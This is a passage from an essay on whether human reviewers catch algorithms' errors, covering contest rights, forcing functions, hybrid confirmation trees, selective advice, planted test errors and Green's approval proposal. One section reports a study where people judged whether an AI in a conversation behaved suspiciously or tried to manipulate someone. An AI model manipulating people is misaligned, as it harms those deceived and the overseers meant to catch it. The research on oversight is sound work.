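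A defendant may reasonably care that a judge listened, even if the judge is bad at predicting who will miss court. But the judge has to actually listen, and glancing at a screen for a second does not show respect. Being heard is also only part of what people want. If the judge politely explained a score that counted one morning twice, the woman who was in hospital would not feel much better about going to jail.

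Some human decisions don't involve detecting errors, such as when Virginia's judges chose to be lenient towards young offenders. The evidence on over-reliance doesn't weaken the case for human judgement in such decisions, although a score can still affect how much weight a judge gives to anything besides risk.

The right to contest a decision is a good safeguard because it makes the reviewer's job easier. When someone contests a refusal with a letter from a hospital, the reviewer has to check a single claim rather than work out which of 1,000 refusals are suspicious. The person with the most to lose has already found the evidence, so the reviewer doesn't have to notice the error unaided, but must still be willing to change the decision.

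The right to contest a decision only helps people who use it. Green points out that many people don't know they can ask for a review or can't afford to pursue one, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they get an answer. In the benefits office example, 70 of the 100 people wrongly refused never challenged the decision. Those who do challenge it may go without the benefit for months, because the ICO gives organisations a month to act on a request, and up to three months if it is complex.

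Human review provides only partial accountability. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for failing to open a file, but not for missing something that no reviewer could have found in it. Responsibility for those errors belongs with whoever chose the algorithm and decided what the reviewer would see. Green argues that a reviewer's presence can distract from those choices even when the review works well, for instance if the algorithm accurately serves an unjust policy.

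The remaining argument, that imperfect review is better than none, is about preventing harm, so it holds only if reviewers have some ability to tell good recommendations from bad. Overriding at random helps only if the algorithm's errors are so frequent or harmful that rejecting all its recommendations would help even more, in which case the institution shouldn't use the algorithm.

Few reviewers are that bad, though, and the argument also depends on what the alternative to review is. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people with an algorithm usually did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the algorithm did better alone. The case for review is therefore stronger where officials would otherwise decide unaided than where decisions could safely be automated. Even where the algorithm is usually better, reviewers may be worth having in case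 it fails badly. Allegheny County's screeners protected some families when the tool began reading zeros, and a county might accept some mistaken overrides in ordinary months in exchange for that protection.

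## Designs that help reviewers catch errors

Most reviewers have less information than Allegheny County's screeners had. Researchers have tried to help reviewers catch errors by changing how the advice is presented, for example by hiding it until the reviewer has formed an opinion.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

A radiologist who sees the software's label first may never look properly at the scan. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and doctors must sometimes consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Software can do this by withholding its recommendation for a while, or until the person has committed to an answer, as in Green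 and Chen's Update condition.

The best-known test of forcing functions is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. People relied less on the AI's wrong recommendations when they used forcing functions than when they saw the recommendation with an explanation. But the paper also reports a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they trusted and liked it. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, so a hospital that let its staff choose would probably end up without the most useful ones.

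The prompts also helped people more if they had a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard. Prompts to check advice may therefore help least with the people who are least inclined to check it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among participants with a low need for cognition.

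A prompt could also make people defend their first answers, so that they reject more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

The other drawback is time. If a radiologist needs two minutes to form an opinion on each scan, 1,000 scans take about 33 hours. That is as long as reading them without the software, so a hospital that bought it to save labour would save none.

### Keeping two judgements separate

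A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer still has to decide what to do when the AI disagrees. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose giving that decision to someone else. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is then

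*p* × *a* + *p* × (1 − *a*) × *p* + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *p*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one.

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 brain scans and is right 85 per cent of the time, while radiologists are right 80 per cent of the time. The first radiologist and the AI are both right on 680 scans. Only the radiologist is right on 120, and the second radiologist confirms 96 of those answers. Only the AI is right on another 170, and the second radiologist confirms 136. Together they get 912 scans right, or 91.2 per cent, which is better than the AI or a radiologist alone.

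The tree corrects 96 of the AI's 150 errors and makes 34 of its 850 right answers wrong. Treated as a single reviewer, the two radiologists have a *d′* of about 2.1, compared with 1.5 for the radiologist who overrode labels directly. The second radiologist reads only the 290 disputed scans, so the average is 1.29 readings per scan. A majority vote among three radiologists would be slightly less accurate, at 89.6 per cent, and would take an average of 2.32 readings per scan.

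On the remaining 30 scans, the first radiologist and the AI are both wrong, and because they agree, nobody looks again. The number of these missed errors grows quickly if the same scans are hard for both the radiologists and the AI. Suppose one scan in five is hard, and errors are independent within the easy scans and within the hard ones. In each row below, the radiologists are still 80 per cent accurate overall and the AI 85 per cent.

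| Overlap in errors | Radiologist right (easy / hard) | AI right (easy / hard) | Both wrong, per 1,000 | Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% / 80% | 85% / 85% | 30 | 91.2% |
| Some | 90% / 40% | 95% / 45% | 70 | 86.0% |
| Heavy | 95% / 20% | 97.5% / 35% | 105 | 82.7% |

With some overlap, the tree is only one percentage point better than the AI alone, and with heavy overlap it is worse. This is partly because the second radiologist will often misread the same scans as the first.

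Real errors do overlap. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing sets of human and AI answers, on skin cancer, fake videos, world events and rearrests. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a vote among three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree every time.

### What the tree gains and what it misses

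Most institutions would be choosing between the tree and ordinary advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, compares the two on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tree did better on all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, although the difference was negligible for beer reviews. It needed a second person in 20 to 49 per cent of cases.

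The gain came from cases where the first human answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right in these cases, people with advice switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time, while the tree's second person sided with it 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, however, people with advice rejected its answer 80 per cent of the time, and the second person did so only 47 per cent of the time.

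These rates give a *d′* of about 0.4 for people with advice and 0.5 for the tree's second person. The second person was therefore hardly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and mostly sided with the AI more often. That improved accuracy because the AI was right in most disagreements.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. At the average rates Berger and colleagues report, the tree would preserve about 80 more of the AI's right answers in every 1,000 cases than people given ordinary advice would, but it would also let through about 27 more of the AI's errors. If missing an error is more than about three times as bad as losing a right answer, ordinary advice does less harm.

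An institution can adjust the tree to suit its priorities. A hospital that is worried about missing cancers can set the AI to flag scans more readily. At the extreme, the AI flags every scan, and a patient is cleared only if both people clear the scan. The hospital would catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms and need more second readings.

The tree's advantage also depends on the skill of both people. It beat ordinary advice by 8 percentage points when the first person was among the weakest performers and by about 2 when they were among the strongest. Gains were largest when the second person, who settles disagreements, was a strong performer, so a hospital could have trainees do the first reading and senior doctors resolve disputes. The tree performed worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on the fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely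 better than guessing and so made poor tiebreakers.

A hospital with one reader per scan would have to hire more readers to use the tree. But European guidelines already recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram independently, and in that setting the tree would save work. All these results come from a tree that the researchers built afterwards from answers people had given separately, so the tiebreakers never knew they were settling a dispute. A doctor who knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed might look harder at the scan, or try to guess which answer came from the AI.

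### Choosing which cases people see

An institution could send people only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Using the AI's confidence to choose those cases looked promising for chest X-rays, but it worked much less well in a broader test by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They asked more than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small language model, questions about science, facts, long documents and deception.

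On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the most common human answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best rule for choosing between the two answers by confidence was right 69.3 per cent of the time, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small, so the gain could easily be luck.

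The gain was small partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have reached only about 78 per cent accuracy. It was also small because the AI was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, the AUC of its confidence was about 0.5, which means confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. When an AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence, a rule based on confidence won't send the question to a person who might have caught the mistake.

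For the questions on which the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7 per cent. The test included only 122 questions, so the lead over the AI amounts to less than one question.

Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

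In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones, nearly nine on average, and passed about a fifth of these to people. This helped with questions that divide naturally, such as those that require looking up several facts. But accuracy fell to zero on the deception questions, where people had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. For a conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening and none about whether the advice was suspicious. A reviewer who sees only the smaller questions can answer each one correctly and still miss the problem.

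The participants were lay people, and experts might have added more. People and the AI also seemed to detect different things. On one set of deception questions, people were better at spotting attempts to manipulate someone, and the AI was better at spotting technical threats. Sending people certain kinds of question might therefore work better than sending them the questions that are difficult for the AI, but the study did not test this.

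### Showing advice only when it should help

Selection can also work the other way round, with people judging every case and the software selecting when to show its advice. Noti and Chen trained a program to do this for Green and Chen's pretrial task, using 6,250 earlier forecasts in which either the person or the algorithm had been closer to the outcome. The program used each new participant's first estimate to decide whether to show the algorithm's estimate, and did so only if that seemed likely to help. In the experiment, 1,096 participants each assessed 50 defendants.

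| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after a first answer | 0.770 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 |

People made better predictions with selective advice than with constant advice, but no better than if they had answered 30 per cent for every defendant. With selective advice, they wrongly expected a violation from fewer of the defendants who committed none (23 per cent, compared with 38 per cent under constant advice), but they missed more of the defendants who did commit one (51 per cent, compared with 42 per cent).

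People gave the advice far more weight when they saw it only occasionally, with an average influence of 0.81 compared with 0.32 when they always saw it. But advice shown at random times had an influence of 0.77, so people seem to have responded more to its rarity than to its quality.

In this design, the software checks the person's judgment for errors, which is nearly the reverse of human review. It could mislead a person who has information the algorithm lacks. Suppose a judge rates a defendant as low risk because he knows she missed court while in the hospital. The program registers only that his estimate is far below the algorithm's, so it may show him the higher figure even though he has good reason to ignore it.

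### Planted errors and second reviews

An institution can use any of these designs and still not know whether its own reviewers are catching errors. To find out, it can mix recommendations it knows are wrong into their work and count how many they reject.

Airports already test baggage screeners with software called *threat image projection*, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. The airport can measure how often screeners catch the fake weapons, and screeners get the prompt feedback that judges and doctors usually lack.

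Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which should help reviewers stay attentive. If software mislabels 2 per cent of scans, planting an equal number of errors would halve the 100 minutes of checking it takes to find one. In laboratory searches, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep searching properly once targets became rare. Other attempts to stop people missing rare targets had failed. The practice worked by making people more willing to report a target, so it could not help with errors they could not see.

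A screener can recognise a gun on sight, but a judge can't recognise a wrong forecast that way. The airport and laboratory results therefore don't show whether planted errors would make judges or doctors better reviewers. Finding out would require a trial that tests whether reviewers who face planted errors catch more real ones.

A fair test of reviewers must mix planted errors with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. It also needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate well. If a radiologist catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent.

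Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. They must also do no harm. A hospital can correct a false label as soon as the radiologist has responded, but a court can hardly show a false score to a judge who is about to decide whether to jail someone. It would have to use closed cases or invented files, but judges who know they are being tested may take more care than usual.

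A second expert can check reviewers' decisions by judging a random sample of ordinary cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision, since people who know the first answer tend to defer to it. But missed errors may be too rare to appear in the sample. If software is wrong on 2 per cent of scans and radiologists catch 60 per cent of its errors, they miss eight errors in every 1,000 scans. A sample of 50 scans would contain none of these about two-thirds of the time. Second reviews are better at finding frequent problems, such as a reviewer who rejects many sound recommendations.

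### Making the institution prove that review works

An institution that already has a person reviewing an algorithm's recommendations has little reason to pay for such tests, because they might show that the reviewer isn't helping. Green would require agencies to run the tests before using an algorithm. Lawmakers would assume that human oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does.

The agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be banned, however accurate the tool. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how reliable the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make most routine decisions by itself. Where a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, people should decide, and should use the algorithm only if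 tests show that it improves their decisions.

Those tests would begin with lay people, who are cheap to recruit, and then move to the professionals who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool, for instance by checking whether overrides differed by race. Good early results may not last, as Kentucky's return to its old bail practices suggests.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the written case before the agency could use the algorithm. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. If the algorithm later did harm, the agency's leaders would find it harder to blame the official who had accepted its recommendation, because they would have signed a document saying that officials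 could oversee it.

For some tools, testing whether review reduces errors takes a modest amount of work. Suppose a hospital expects reviewers to correct the labels on 30 scans in every 1,000 and introduce errors on 10. Comparing the labels before and after review on about 800 scans with known answers would give it an 80 per cent chance of confirming the benefit. At two minutes a scan, that is about 27 hours of reading, plus the time needed to establish the right answers. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the software changed substantially, which could become a lot of work for language models that developers update every few months.

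Courts face a harder problem because of selective labels. They could test judges on old cases in which the defendant was released, but those cases leave out the people judges considered most dangerous. Tests on lay people may also mislead, because members of the public showed selective adherence in the Dutch experiments and civil servants did not.

Green's proposal also raises a question of fairness, because it requires proof that an algorithm should be used but sets no such test for officials who decide unaided. People with an algorithm usually do better than people alone, so a long approval process could delay an improvement. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can pursue other reforms. That is true, but some agencies will do nothing. Public approval also has limits, because a council that can sensibly decide whether its city should use facial recognition is still poorly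 placed to judge whether an experiment on reviewers was sound.

### Giving reviewers a job they can do

An agency that passes such a test still has to decide who checks what. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects the report for one patient. Developers watch results across many patients and retrain the system if its accuracy slips. A compliance officer makes sure the hospital meets its legal duties, and can order retraining if patients' reports reveal a problem.

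Dividing the work this way fits what reviewers can realistically learn. A radiologist might have to read 4,000 scans to find out how well the software handles one unusual kind, whereas someone with data from 20 hospitals could find out in a few weeks and warn every radiologist about any weakness. But nobody can learn from pooled data that a particular woman was in hospital on the day of her hearings, so somebody has to look at individual cases too.

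How people feel about reviewing also affects whether they keep doing it well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), in which psychologists and computer scientists supervised an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades.

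Faas and colleagues turned these reactions into twelve suggestions for designers, which include helping reviewers understand their responsibilities, see how the AI reaches its grades, and talk to other reviewers. The suggestions still need testing because the workshops recorded what people wanted and did not measure how many wrong grades they caught.

Designs that direct reviewers to selected cases may also conflict with the law. A university that let its staff concentrate on borderline grades would probably make better use of their time, but under the ICO's draft guidance, the grades that nobody checked would have no meaningful human involvement. To satisfy the regulator on that point, the university would have to have its staff check every answer and give them enough time to do it properly.
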